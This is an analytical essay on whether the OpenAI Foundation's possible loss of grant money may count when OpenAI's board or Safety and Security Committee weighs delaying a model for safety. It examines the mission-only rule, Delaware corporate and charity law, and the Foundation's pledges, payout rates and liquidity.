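The best evidence that a delay hurt OpenAI comes from the company itself. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay credited to OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay states that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

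OpenAI had a motive to stress this cost, because the essay argues for shared safety standards that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But the company was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at the time, which gave it little reason to exaggerate how far it had fallen behind. The pause probably did cost OpenAI something, but without a figure, nobody can tell whether the cost was larger than the losses the safety work may have prevented.

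The financial cost of a delay also depends on what rivals do. In the worked example, a six-month delay lowers the stake's value by $28 billion if rivals take a tenth of the business, but by only $3 billion if they wait too. A director who worries about lost grants therefore has a reason to support safety rules that also bind OpenAI's rivals. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman had already discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies. Such an agreement may be hard to reach.

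## How far the Foundation's grants depend on the share price

If a delay takes $18 billion off a $250 billion stake, the Foundation is 7.2% poorer. Its grants would shrink by the same percentage only if it gave away a fixed share of its wealth every year. So far it has pledged specific dollar amounts, which total much less than the stake is worth.

### What the Foundation has promised and paid

The grants were small until recently. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for AI safety research, as Observer reported in March 2026. Nearly all of the $41 million it granted in 2025 came from one program, the People-First AI Fund. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations, which may spend it as they like. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate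 $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes recipients whose work includes job training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

The pledges are far larger. WTOP News notes that the $25 billion commitment has no time frame. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the next year. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists several smaller commitments that followed in the spring and early summer.

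| Announced | Purpose | Amount | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Health research and AI resilience | $25 billion | No timetable |
| March 2026 | All programs, over the next year | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved by early December |
| Spring 2026 | Workers and the economy | $250 million | An initial commitment |
| Spring 2026 | Life sciences, especially Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Still forthcoming in June |
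| Spring 2026 | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Not yet paid in June |
| June 2026 | Community groups | $59.5 million | Grantees named |

These amounts overlap. Taylor counted part of the $1 billion toward the $25 billion, and the money for community groups counts toward the $1 billion. The four smaller commitments add up to about $540 million. If they all belong to the $1 billion, the Foundation had announced a purpose for just over half of it by June.

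The Foundation has since moved faster than it promised. It approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and has already paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT Home's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the Foundation's latest tax return. At that rate, $1.5 billion a year, it would need almost 17 years to commit the full $25 billion, even if every grant counted toward that total.

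### What an $18 billion loss does to grants

A charity's payout rate is the share of its wealth that it gives away in a year. If the rate stays fixed, annual grants fall by the payout rate times the loss of wealth. Grants of $1 billion a year from a $250 billion stake are a payout of 0.4%, so losing $18 billion would reduce annual grants by $72 million. At a payout of 5%, the Foundation would give away $12.5 billion a year, and the same loss would reduce that by $900 million.

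The 5% figure comes from American tax law, which requires a private foundation, typically a charity funded by one family or company, to pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a public charity. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as one after the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain still uses 5% as a standard, and criticizes the Foundation for planning to spend less than 1% of a stake worth almost $200 billion. A 5% payout from that stake would be about $10 billion a year.

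If the 5% rule did apply, a lower share price would reduce the minimum the Foundation had to give, but it could still give more. Its current pledge is a dollar amount, so it can lose $18 billion and still give $1 billion, without cutting any grants that year. Its payout rate would rise from 0.40% to 0.43%.

The loss would still matter eventually, because the Foundation can't give away money that it no longer has. If its shares grow at the same rate that its directors use to discount future grants, the lost grants will add up to the full $18 billion in present value at any fixed payout rate above zero. A lower payout rate delays the losses. At 0.4% a year, only about $1.4 billion of the lost grants would fall in the first 20 years, compared with about $11.5 billion at 5%.

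Timing matters more to this charity than to most. When Taylor announced the recapitalization, he said it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If the money is mainly useful before AGI arrives, grants that the Foundation would have made in the 2050s shouldn't count for much against a delay in 2026. A delay that also postponed AGI might even help, because the Foundation would have longer to spend its money. This reasoning applies less well to health research, because a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would still be worth having in 2050 unless AI had already found one.

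### Turning shares into cash

Nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in unlisted shares, so it has to raise cash for its grants. It could sell shares, borrow against them, collect dividends or accept gifts from the company.

**Selling shares.** OpenAI's employees have sold large amounts of stock even though the company is not listed. In October 2025, current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years sold $6.6 billion worth at a $500 billion valuation, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of employees' shares at an $852 billion valuation, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. If the Foundation sold that much stock, the proceeds would pay for more than four years of grants at its current pace.

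The offers were for employees, so the Foundation may not be able to sell on the same terms. Private companies often restrict who may sell shares and to whom. A stock market listing would bring many more buyers, but the banks that arrange a listing usually ask existing holders not to sell for about six months afterwards. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 and the Foundation agrees to this, the Foundation could not sell on the market until at least the second half of that year.

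Even then, American securities rules limit how much a controlling shareholder can sell on the open market without registering the sale, but the limit is at least 1% of the company's shares every three months. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, that is $12.5 billion, more than eight years of grants at the current pace, so the rule would hardly restrict the Foundation.

A safety delay could affect grants by postponing the listing, even if it did not change the value of the shares. The effect would be serious only if the Foundation had no other way to raise cash in the meantime.

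The Foundation could borrow against some of its shares to fund grants without selling them. It would have to pay interest, and if the share price fell far enough, the lender might demand more collateral or sell the shares. A small loan carries little of this risk. If the Foundation borrowed $1 billion against its whole $250 billion stake, the shares would have to lose more than 99% of their value before they were worth less than the loan.

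A dividend normally goes to all ordinary shareholders in proportion to their holdings. For the Foundation to receive $1 billion on its 26% stake, OpenAI would have to pay out about $3.8 billion in total. That is more than a quarter of its 2025 revenue, which was $13.07 billion according to leaked accounts discussed in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, so it is unlikely to pay a dividend soon.

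OpenAI Group could donate cash to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain describes an agreement with the attorneys general that already requires the company to provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge. A cash gift would cost the company less than a dividend that gave the Foundation the same amount, because a dividend would also go to the other shareholders. The size of the gift would depend on how much cash the company could spare rather than directly on the share price. A delay might still reduce that spare cash.

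The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and granted $41 million that year, so it must have used at least one outside source of money in 2025 or soon afterwards. Charities often record a grant when they promise it, so some of the cash may not have been paid out until 2026. Ordinary donors could not have covered the gap if 2025 resembled 2024, when the Foundation received $4,433 in contributions, according to OpenAI's tax return for that year. The Effective Altruism Forum post *USD1 billion is not enough* states that the first grants were "evidently funded with their equity", but this seems to be an inference, and a gift from the company could also explain them.

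The later payments are more informative. The Foundation paid out several hundred million dollars in 2026 while OpenAI was still a private company, so it evidently had some way to fund grants on that scale without waiting for a stock market listing. It might still have to wait for a listing before it could spend $10 billion a year.

### The limit on grants today

If the Foundation lost $18 billion, its remaining wealth would still cover its current grants more than 150 times over. Its payments in 2026 suggest that it can also get the cash to fund them. The limit now seems to be how quickly it can hire people, choose projects and check that the money does some good.

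OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists one employee at the nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, the OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, almost five months after it received its stake, and it still had no chief executive in September. In August the Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations to build the systems needed to give away much more money.

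The staff the Foundation has hired will also have to manage grants on a larger scale than before. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences work, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at his previous employer, Coefficient Giving. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to his program and AI resilience together, which is 50 times that figure.

The OpenAI Foundation does not seem to be short of applicants. Its *Committing to communities* calls the response to the first People-First AI Fund "overwhelming". But those applicants were small community groups, and laboratories with good $100 million projects may be harder to find.

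This limit is already loosening. The Foundation approved more than 20 times as much in eight months of 2026 as it granted in all of 2025. If its grantmaking keeps growing at a similar rate, its wealth could begin to limit its grants within a few years. Its directors may also be spending slowly on purpose because they expect the shares to rise. If so, hiring more people would not make them spend the whole stake sooner, and a lower share price could reduce their long-term plans even if this year's grants stayed the same.

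For now, though, an extra $18 billion would probably not increase the Foundation's grants. A director who wants to fund more research next year would achieve more by filling the vacant jobs than by releasing a model early. Some of the projects the Foundation supports might also be funded without it. Not For Private Gain points to RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation is a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would have paid for such a project anyway, the workers would lose nothing when the Foundation had less to give.

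### How pledges can still create pressure

Directors may feel pressure to protect the share price long before the Foundation runs short of money. Once the Foundation has named a program, hired someone to run it and invited applications, people begin to plan around the grants. A laboratory may recruit scientists for a five-year study after receiving money for only the first year. If OpenAI's valuation drops after a delay, the laboratory's head may worry about funding for the other four years, and the Foundation's staff will hear about that concern.

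Taylor presented the company's success as a way to pay for more philanthropy, so people could reasonably expect less giving when the valuation falls, even if the Foundation has not announced any cuts.

Critics who want larger grants add to this pressure, perhaps unintentionally. They measure the Foundation's giving against the value of its stake, so every rise in the valuation makes $1 billion look less generous. If they persuaded the Foundation to pay out 5% a year, it would do much more good with its money, but its grants would also follow the share price more closely. The $18 billion loss would then cost grantees $900 million a year instead of nothing or $72 million, which would strengthen the forgone-grants argument.

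Some of the Foundation's staff might resist the argument. For example, someone in the AI resilience program who works on defenses against AI-assisted biological attacks has a reason to welcome a delay that gives those defenses time to improve, even if next year's budget is a little smaller.

The Foundation's stake would also cover its pledges after a much larger loss than the delay would cause. After an $18 billion loss from the delay, a $250 billion stake would still be worth more than nine times the Foundation's largest pledge, its $25 billion commitment. The stake could lose 90% of its value before it was worth less than that pledge, and the Foundation does not have to pay the whole pledge at once. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not clarified whether the Foundation's shares might be used. If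 the Foundation supplied all of OpenAI's contribution, it would lose $50 billion in this example, nearly three times as much as through the delay, and its remaining stake would still be worth eight times its largest pledge.

This reply is weaker if the share price falls when nobody wants to buy. A stake worth $232 billion on paper doesn't help a grantee whose payment is due next month if the Foundation can't sell any of it. New pledges could also use up the safety margin. If the Foundation promised $200 billion because its shares had risen to $250 billion, it would be unable to pay in full after a fall of just over a fifth.

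The Foundation could guard against both problems by raising the money for a pledge before announcing it. If it sold $1 billion of shares and bought government bonds with the proceeds, next year's grantees could expect their money whatever happened to OpenAI's valuation. Setting aside the full $25 billion would be harder before OpenAI goes public, because that is more than three times the value of the shares OpenAI's employees sold in August.

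## What directors may consider when they decide on safety

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law governs most decisions by OpenAI Group's directors. It requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A director generally meets this duty if she informs herself, has no conflict of interest, and makes a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve.

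If the board considers raising the price of ChatGPT subscriptions, directors may count the extra profit. They may also consider that about a quarter of any rise in the company's value would belong to the Foundation, a charity that funds medical research. This needs no special argument, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the statute requires directors to consider stockholders' financial interests.

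When the same board decides whether a model is safe to release, the mission-only rule replaces this balance, and it is much less clear that she may mention the charity's shares.

### The wording of the mission-only rule

When OpenAI Group's board decides on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", it must consider only the mission and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". This rule is part of the company's certificate, and paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General describes it. The Delaware Department of Justice lists a matching requirement among its conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization, though its summary also covers issues related to the enterprise's technology.

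Not For Private Gain locates the rule in the second paragraph of the certificate's Article III, which also states the mission. The Foundation's veto covers that whole article, so managers and outside investors can't remove the rule by themselves.

The rule in effect removes "pecuniary interests", the statute's own term, from what directors balance under section 365. The words "any other interest" seem to remove the interests of people affected by the company's conduct as well. That would leave only the public benefit, which for OpenAI Group is the mission.

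In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of the proposed company would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate changed the statute's default. The operating agreement of OpenAI's previous for-profit arm had put the mission above everything else. The attorneys general preserved that priority for safety and security, but not for matters such as pricing or hiring.

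### Two readings of the rule

On the strict reading, directors may not consider the value of the Foundation's stake when they decide on a safety delay, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the value of its shares is a pecuniary interest.

On the rival reading, lost grants are a loss to the mission, so directors who consider them are doing what the rule requires. The OpenAI Foundation's website supports this reading by describing its grant programs as "advancing our mission". So does the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The passage that Wiblin read out on the 80,000 Hours podcast includes "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" in the nonprofit's purpose and allows it to support efforts to distribute AGI's "associated benefits". Giving money away is therefore one legitimate way for the Foundation to pursue its mission, though the passage doesn't make it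 the most important way.

The text of the rule favors the strict reading. It contains no exception for the Foundation, although everyone involved in the recapitalization knew that the Foundation would own about a quarter of the company. Most of the memorandum's paragraphs refer to the Foundation separately, as "the NFP". If the drafters had wanted to let directors consider the Foundation's financial interest, they could have barred only the interests of stockholders other than the NFP.

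A defender of the rival reading can answer that the ban only spells out what "only the Mission" leaves out, so it can't exclude something that belongs to the mission. The phrase "any other interest" supports this answer somewhat. Read literally, it would stop directors from considering the interests of people whom a dangerous model might injure, which would be absurd because protecting those people is a large part of the mission. Their interests must therefore count as part of the mission even though they are also "other interests", and perhaps the charity's grants can too.

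But the rule names stockholders' money and covers people at risk of injury only through a catch-all phrase. Injuries also bear on the mission directly, whereas a lower share price sets the mission back only if it leads the Foundation to give less and the forgone grants would have helped AGI benefit humanity. At its current rate of giving, the Foundation could probably absorb the loss without cutting any grants soon.

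The stated aims of the attorneys general also support the strict reading. Jennings wanted the safety mission to come first and "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC". If the Foundation's directors release a model because a delay would reduce the company's sales and therefore the value of the Foundation's shares, the company's financial interests have influenced a safety decision, even if the proceeds would go to charity.

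Paragraph 21 of the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training to ensure that their duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". A defender of the argument could stress the word "private", since grants to charity are not private gain. Both attorneys general also insisted on fair financial terms for the nonprofit, which suggests they thought its wealth useful to the mission. But they protected that wealth through the terms of the exchange, and they accepted a safety rule that made no exception for the nonprofit's wealth.

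In practice, the rival reading would bring back much of the interest that the rule excludes. The Foundation holds the same type of stock as other investors, so directors can't count its loss without counting a fixed fraction of everyone's. In the earlier example of a company worth $1,000 billion, postponing all income by six months costs stockholders $72 billion, including $18 billion for the Foundation. Directors would have to ignore the whole sum under the strict reading, but could count the Foundation's share under the rival one. A manager who wanted to argue for investors could then do so by citing lost medical research.

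A hospital might similarly tell its triage nurses to consider only medical need, never a patient's wealth. That instruction would do little good if a nurse could move a rich donor up the queue because his gifts pay for beds.

Under the rival reading, the rule would still exclude the other stockholders' $54 billion, but every fall in the share price would count to some degree against a delay.

The strict reading has a drawback too. Suppose the Foundation planned to sell shares next month to pay for a system that detects new epidemics, and a delay would make the sale impossible. People might die for lack of the system, but the directors would have to ignore this because it resulted from a fall in the value of the Foundation's shares. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones. A rule that creates such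 a reason will sometimes lead to a worse decision. It can still be worth having if people would make worse mistakes when judging each case separately, and directors under heavy pressure from investors might well make them.

The strict reading also excludes financial arguments for a delay. In the earlier example, avoiding an accident saved $15 billion of the stake's value on average. A director cannot count that money in favor of waiting, but she can count the harm the accident would do to people.

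No court appears to have ruled on which reading is right. Whitmer said in November 2025 that there had been no reported case of stockholders suing to enforce a PBC's mission, so judges have little precedent to follow. The strict reading seems more convincing because it fits the wording and purpose of the rule. Even a director who prefers the other reading should count only the grants that a delay would cancel, not the whole fall in the stake's value.

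### Whether the mission requires commercial success

The nonprofit's purpose clause does not require OpenAI to succeed as a business in order to fulfill its mission, which makes the rival reading less plausible. The clause allows the nonprofit to carry out or fund research, and the certificate states that the nonprofit is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* says that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that building AGI is not its mission. In its 2026 review, Not For Private Gain added that OpenAI's task is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity whether or not OpenAI builds it.

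OpenAI's tax return for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its summary of the mission. Fortune (2026) quotes the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who took the changes in wording as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. The changes probably have little effect on the mission-only rule, because paragraph 3 of the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate. The purpose clause there still mentions efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology.

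The company has agreed to follow the OpenAI Charter in carrying out the mission, and the Charter treats money as a means to that mission. In the Charter, OpenAI says it expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. It also says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

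The Charter goes further by promising to help a like-minded project that is close to AGI rather than compete with it. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

Suppose that happened, and withdrawing from the race halved OpenAI's value. A Foundation with a $250 billion stake would lose $125 billion, about seven times the $18 billion cost of postponing all income by six months. If the mission can require OpenAI to accept that loss, preserving the stake can only be a way of serving the mission, and directors may have to give it up when another way works better.

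This promise may be hard to enforce. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the company's certificate, and it is not. OpenAI has also not explained how it would decide whether a rival shared its values. But the company repeated the general idea in its essay of 30 November 2026. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI concluded that it would rather go without superintelligence than create it and lose human control.

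OpenAI has also described the mission in more commercial terms. In a policy submission to the US government in March 2025, it wrote that it builds AI to help people solve hard problems, because this lets AI benefit the most people. Not For Private Gain warns that readers could take this to mean that OpenAI serves its mission mainly by making useful tools. On that reading, every lost subscription would set the mission back, and the mission-only rule would exclude almost nothing.

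A delay that might bankrupt OpenAI is a harder case for the strict reading. Directors could surely consider that danger, since a bankrupt company couldn't make its own models safe or help others do so. A defender of the rival reading could then ask why directors may treat the company's money, but not the charity's, as a means to the mission.

On one view, bankruptcy matters because of what OpenAI could no longer do, not because its stockholders would be poorer. If the Foundation's money counts in the same way, a loss matters only if it would stop the Foundation from doing something the mission needs. A six-month delay is unlikely to stop either organization from doing such work, because OpenAI reportedly has enough cash for almost three years and the Foundation's stake is worth many times its pledges.

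### Whom the rule binds

The SSC will probably face the forgone-grants argument first, because the committee can stop a release by itself. Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, it oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, with authority the nonprofit's board granted in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The paragraph also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

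Under paragraph 11, the committee may also require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Wiblin thought the committee could probably also prevent training it considered dangerous. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so outsiders can't check the exact limits of the committee's authority.

Paragraph 8 places the mission-only duty on the company's board and extends it to "all actions and decisions" of SSC members in that role. A company's certificate does not ordinarily govern how a committee of its stockholder makes decisions. Paragraph 8's reference to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law may explain how this one can, because that section allows a certificate to give some of a board's powers and duties to other people.

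The rule probably covers everyone on the SSC, not only the company's directors. Otherwise it would not cover Kolter or Christiano, who sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. These two, who have no duties to investors, could then consider the value of the Foundation's shares while the rest of the committee could not, which the attorneys general are unlikely to have intended.

Paragraph 8 does not mention the Foundation's full board. Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" and with loyalty and care. They can still consider money, since they could hardly set a grant budget or decide whether to sell shares without doing so. How far directors may rely on the forgone-grants argument therefore depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding.

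| Who decides | Subject | Main source of the duty | Whether lost grants may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board | Safety and security | Paragraph 8 | No, on the strict reading |
| SSC | Safety and security | Paragraph 8 | No, on the strict reading |
| OpenAI Group's board | Other business | Section 365 | Yes, as part of stockholders' financial interests |
| The Foundation's full board | Appointments, approvals, investments and grants | Paragraph 5 | Yes, so far as the grants serve the mission |

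Directors could use this difference to get around the rule. Suppose most of the Foundation's directors thought that the SSC's delays were costing the charity too much. They would have to give California's attorney general advance notice before materially narrowing the committee's authority. But the memorandum doesn't require notice for replacing members, although the chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. The directors could replace cautious members with people more willing to take risks, who might approve releases without thinking about grants.

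The same problem arises when the Foundation chooses the company's directors. If two candidates are equally careful about safety but one is better at running a business, the Foundation may reasonably choose the better manager, partly because the company's growth would pay for more grants. Removing a director for voting for an expensive delay would be different, because it would punish him for following the mission-only rule and give his colleagues a reason not to follow it next time.

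Paragraph 5 doesn't expressly forbid such a removal, but the removal would be hard to defend as furthering the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission.

According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation can remove directors, and so can stockholders by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted a 26% holding against a removal, the removal would need support from holders of about 90% of the remaining shares. The Foundation's ordinary shares can therefore protect a careful director from angry investors, as well as pay for grants.

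A Foundation director might see this as a reason, apart from grants, to protect the stake. The protection depends on how many shares the Foundation owns, not on their price. A delay does not change that number, but selling shares to pay for grants would reduce it and weaken the protection.

### Four decisions near the boundary

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. Whitmer thought the SSC could arguably decide for itself what qualifies. The classification matters because directors may consider stockholders' financial interests on other issues but not on safety and security issues.

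Holding back a dangerous model clearly falls under the mission-only rule. If the SSC believes a model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, it must not weigh lost sales against that danger. The company may still decide for commercial reasons how to use the extra time. If the safety work takes six weeks and managers want another two to improve the model's writing, those two weeks are an ordinary business matter.

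It is less clear whether the mission-only rule covers limiting a feature for teenagers. Suppose OpenAI is considering barring users under 18 from long conversations with an AI companion, which would cost it $300 million a year in sales. The memorandum deals with risks to teenagers in paragraph 12, separately from the SSC, so a director might conclude that the rule doesn't apply. Paragraph 12 requires OpenAI to keep taking measures to reduce those risks, but it doesn't specify which measures or bar directors from considering their cost.

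However, OpenAI (2026) listed youth safety under the heading "Safety" in its public policy agenda of June 2026. Bonta said that safety would be a priority and that his top priority was "protecting our kids", according to Claims Journal (2026). Since OpenAI and Bonta, who negotiated the rule, both seem to treat harm to teenagers as a safety issue, the rule probably applies. If a court disagreed, directors would balance the lost sales against teenagers' interests under section 365, and the Foundation's share of the loss could count.

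Lobbying is an even harder case. Jolyen notes in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* that in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI later supported several state safety measures. The mission-only rule did not exist in 2024, but if a similar bill were proposed today, it would be unclear whether OpenAI's board could consider the cost to stockholders in deciding whether to oppose it.

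Paragraph 8 covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which is broad enough to include the bill, since it would concern safety. But the SSC's role is to oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models, not what its lobbyists tell legislators. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. If the rule doesn't cover it, OpenAI could, for financial reasons, lobby against a law requiring a delay, even though its directors aren't allowed to reject the same delay for those reasons.

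Decisions about data centers are usually ordinary business decisions, and OpenAI's policy agenda lists infrastructure separately from safety. If the board cancels a data center because electricity has become too expensive, section 365 applies and the board may consider stockholders' returns. But if the board postpones the same data center because it doesn't want to train a more powerful model before safeguards are ready, it is making a safety decision, even though the effect on builders and suppliers is the same.

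If a board wants to postpone a data center both for safety and to save money, it has to ask whether the safety reason would justify the postponement by itself. If so, the directors are not allowed to reject the postponement because of its cost to stockholders, including, on the strict reading, the Foundation. Otherwise, they can still postpone the data center to save money, but they should not call it a safety delay.

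## Whether a charity may accept a lower return for its purpose

The strong version of the forgone-grants argument depends on a duty to protect the Foundation's endowment. Read strictly, the mission-only rule would stop SSC members from acting on such a duty. But an opponent of a delay could answer that a company's charter can't release a charity's directors from their duties to the charity. Whether those duties include protecting the endowment depends on the general law about how charities manage their money.

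### The Kirby foundation's shares

The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1991. Three siblings had sued their brother Fred over control of the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a charitable corporation that their grandfather had endowed. In 1985 the foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, a holding company that Fred also chaired, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Tax limits on foundations' business holdings forced the foundation to sell most of the shares. It swapped, at market prices, about 1.1 million of them for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned.

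Delaware's attorney general joined the lawsuit and argued that the charity should have received more, partly because the swap saved Alleghany $26 million in tax. The court found that a swap at market prices was fair to the charity, because any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount. It also found that the charity's directors did not have to win a share of Alleghany's tax savings.

The court also said that if Alleghany had offered less than other buyers would pay, the charity would have had to look elsewhere. An opponent of a safety delay could cite this passage, but accepting a low price would only have enriched Alleghany, whose shares the charity's directors also owned, without advancing the charity's purposes. When OpenAI delays a model for safety, by contrast, it gives up money to protect the people the Foundation exists to benefit.

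The Delaware Supreme Court said that a charity's directors have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The rule against threatening a charity's goals or jeopardizing its assets, which Not For Private Gain quotes, comes from this passage. The court did not rank the two parts of the duty, but it derived both from the limited charitable purpose for which the founder had created the corporation. Protecting assets can't mean keeping them as large as possible, because every grant reduces them.

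The judgment also gives directors broad discretion. Judges may not second-guess a charity's valid decisions any more than a business's, but they will examine a charity's decisions more closely if someone claims that a transaction threatens its purpose or assets. Even independent directors can't validly approve a transaction that clearly threatens either. An $18 billion loss would be hard to call a clear threat to the charity's assets, because it would not force the Foundation to cut its current grants. A delay likely to bankrupt OpenAI would be easier to call one.

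The attorney general had wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids trustees to make deals in which they have a personal interest. The court instead applied the more flexible rules of corporate law, because Kirby had chosen to set up a corporation. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation too, so its directors probably have more freedom than trustees would.

### The prudent management act

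The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model law on how charities should invest, is the statute that comes closest to supporting the strong version. According to *Beyond PRIs* (Cornell, 2026), every state except Pennsylvania has adopted it with minor variations, so Delaware and California both have versions. The California Attorney General's memorandum ties the directors' duties to Delaware law, which makes the Delaware version the natural starting point.

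The Delaware Code's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* requires the people who manage a charity's funds to act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. They must consider the charity's purposes. They must also consider eight factors, where relevant:

- general economic conditions;
- the possible effect of inflation or deflation;
- the tax consequences of a decision;
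- the role each investment plays in the whole portfolio;
- the expected total return;
- the charity's other resources;
- its need to distribute money and to preserve capital;
- an asset's special relationship or special value to the charity's purposes.

Opponents of a delay can cite the expected return and the need to preserve capital, while supporters can cite the stake's special value to the mission. The act doesn't rank these factors, so directors don't automatically breach it by accepting a lower return.

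Delaware's version also lets charities consider "social, environmental or governance values" when sustainable investment strategies align with their purposes. The safety of a company's products could plausibly count as a social value, though legislators may have been thinking mainly of climate change. The Foundation hardly needs this permission, because developing AI safely is already part of its stated purpose.

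Under the act, an "endowment" includes only funds that a charity can't spend in full right away because of the terms of a gift, not money that the charity chooses to set aside. The Foundation received its shares in exchange for older claims on OpenAI's business, and no public document suggests that a donor restricted how quickly it could spend them. If none did, the stake isn't an endowment under the act, and the directors could decide to give away $18 billion next year. It would be strange if they could spend that sum on preventing pandemics but had a duty not to lose it by preventing a dangerous release.

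If the delay lowers OpenAI's share price, the Foundation gets something in return, which is a lower risk that OpenAI's model hurts people. An opponent of the delay could object that a fall in the share price, unlike a grant, buys nothing, but that is true only of most falls and not of this one. The directors still have to ask whether the reduction in risk is worth the money, as they would with a grant.

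The directors would have to judge this before they knew the outcome, and under the Delaware Code, compliance depends on the facts at the time of the decision. If a committee held back a model because it appeared able to hack into power stations, and researchers discovered four months later that the tests were faulty, the delay would have been unnecessary. But the directors would not have acted imprudently if they had good reason to trust the tests.

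The act may not cover the Foundation. One section confines it "solely to trusts and estates" that fall within its definitions, and the Foundation is a corporation. But the definitions expressly include corporations, so the section may be meant only to exclude private family trusts. If it does exclude charitable corporations, the Foundation's directors would be subject only to the general duties in *Oberly v. Kirby*, which give them more freedom.

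It is also unclear whether a safety delay counts as managing an investment, since the SSC doesn't buy or sell shares when it halts a release. A defender of the strong version could compare the Foundation to a charity that owns an apartment building and leaves it empty, which is managing an investment badly without selling anything. This is a reasonable point about a controlling owner. But if the charity had emptied the building because the wiring was dangerous, few people would call the decision imprudent, even though it lost just as much rent.

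### Investment or part of the mission

The act does not apply to program-related assets, which a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose rather than as investments. The official comments on the uniform act give the example of a university that buys land next to its campus for a dormitory, even though the land might be a poor commercial investment. Another example is a charity that makes cheap loans to businesses in poor urban areas. The charity hopes to get its money back, so the loans are partly investments, but it makes them mainly to help the area.

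Cornell argues that the eight factors do not apply to such loans, and that the charity should instead take precautions suited to its purpose, such as setting reasonable credit standards. As general counsel of Social Finance, a nonprofit that advises on investments meant to do good, she has a professional interest in a broad exemption, but the exemption itself is in the statute.

Federal tax law defines a program-related investment as one that a private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose, with no significant aim of earning income or capital gains and no political purpose. No statute defines a mission-related investment, but the term usually means one that suits the charity's purpose and is also meant to earn close to a market return. A cancer charity makes a program-related investment if it lends money to a clinic at low interest, and a mission-related one if it buys shares in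 a drug company because it expects both new treatments and a healthy profit. The law firm MSK's *Understanding UPMIFA* explains that the prudent management act doesn't apply to program-related investments, in which the charitable purpose comes first.

The Foundation's Class N shares look like program-related assets. The Foundation holds them to control OpenAI, so it would be odd to ask whether they earn a good return.

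The ordinary shares are harder to classify. The nonprofit created OpenAI's business to raise money for its own research, rather than buying the shares as a speculation. The company has the same mission as the charity, and the votes attached to the shares could help protect a careful director from other stockholders. On this view, OpenAI is to the Foundation roughly what a hospital is to a medical charity, which may keep an unprofitable emergency ward open because the hospital exists to treat patients.

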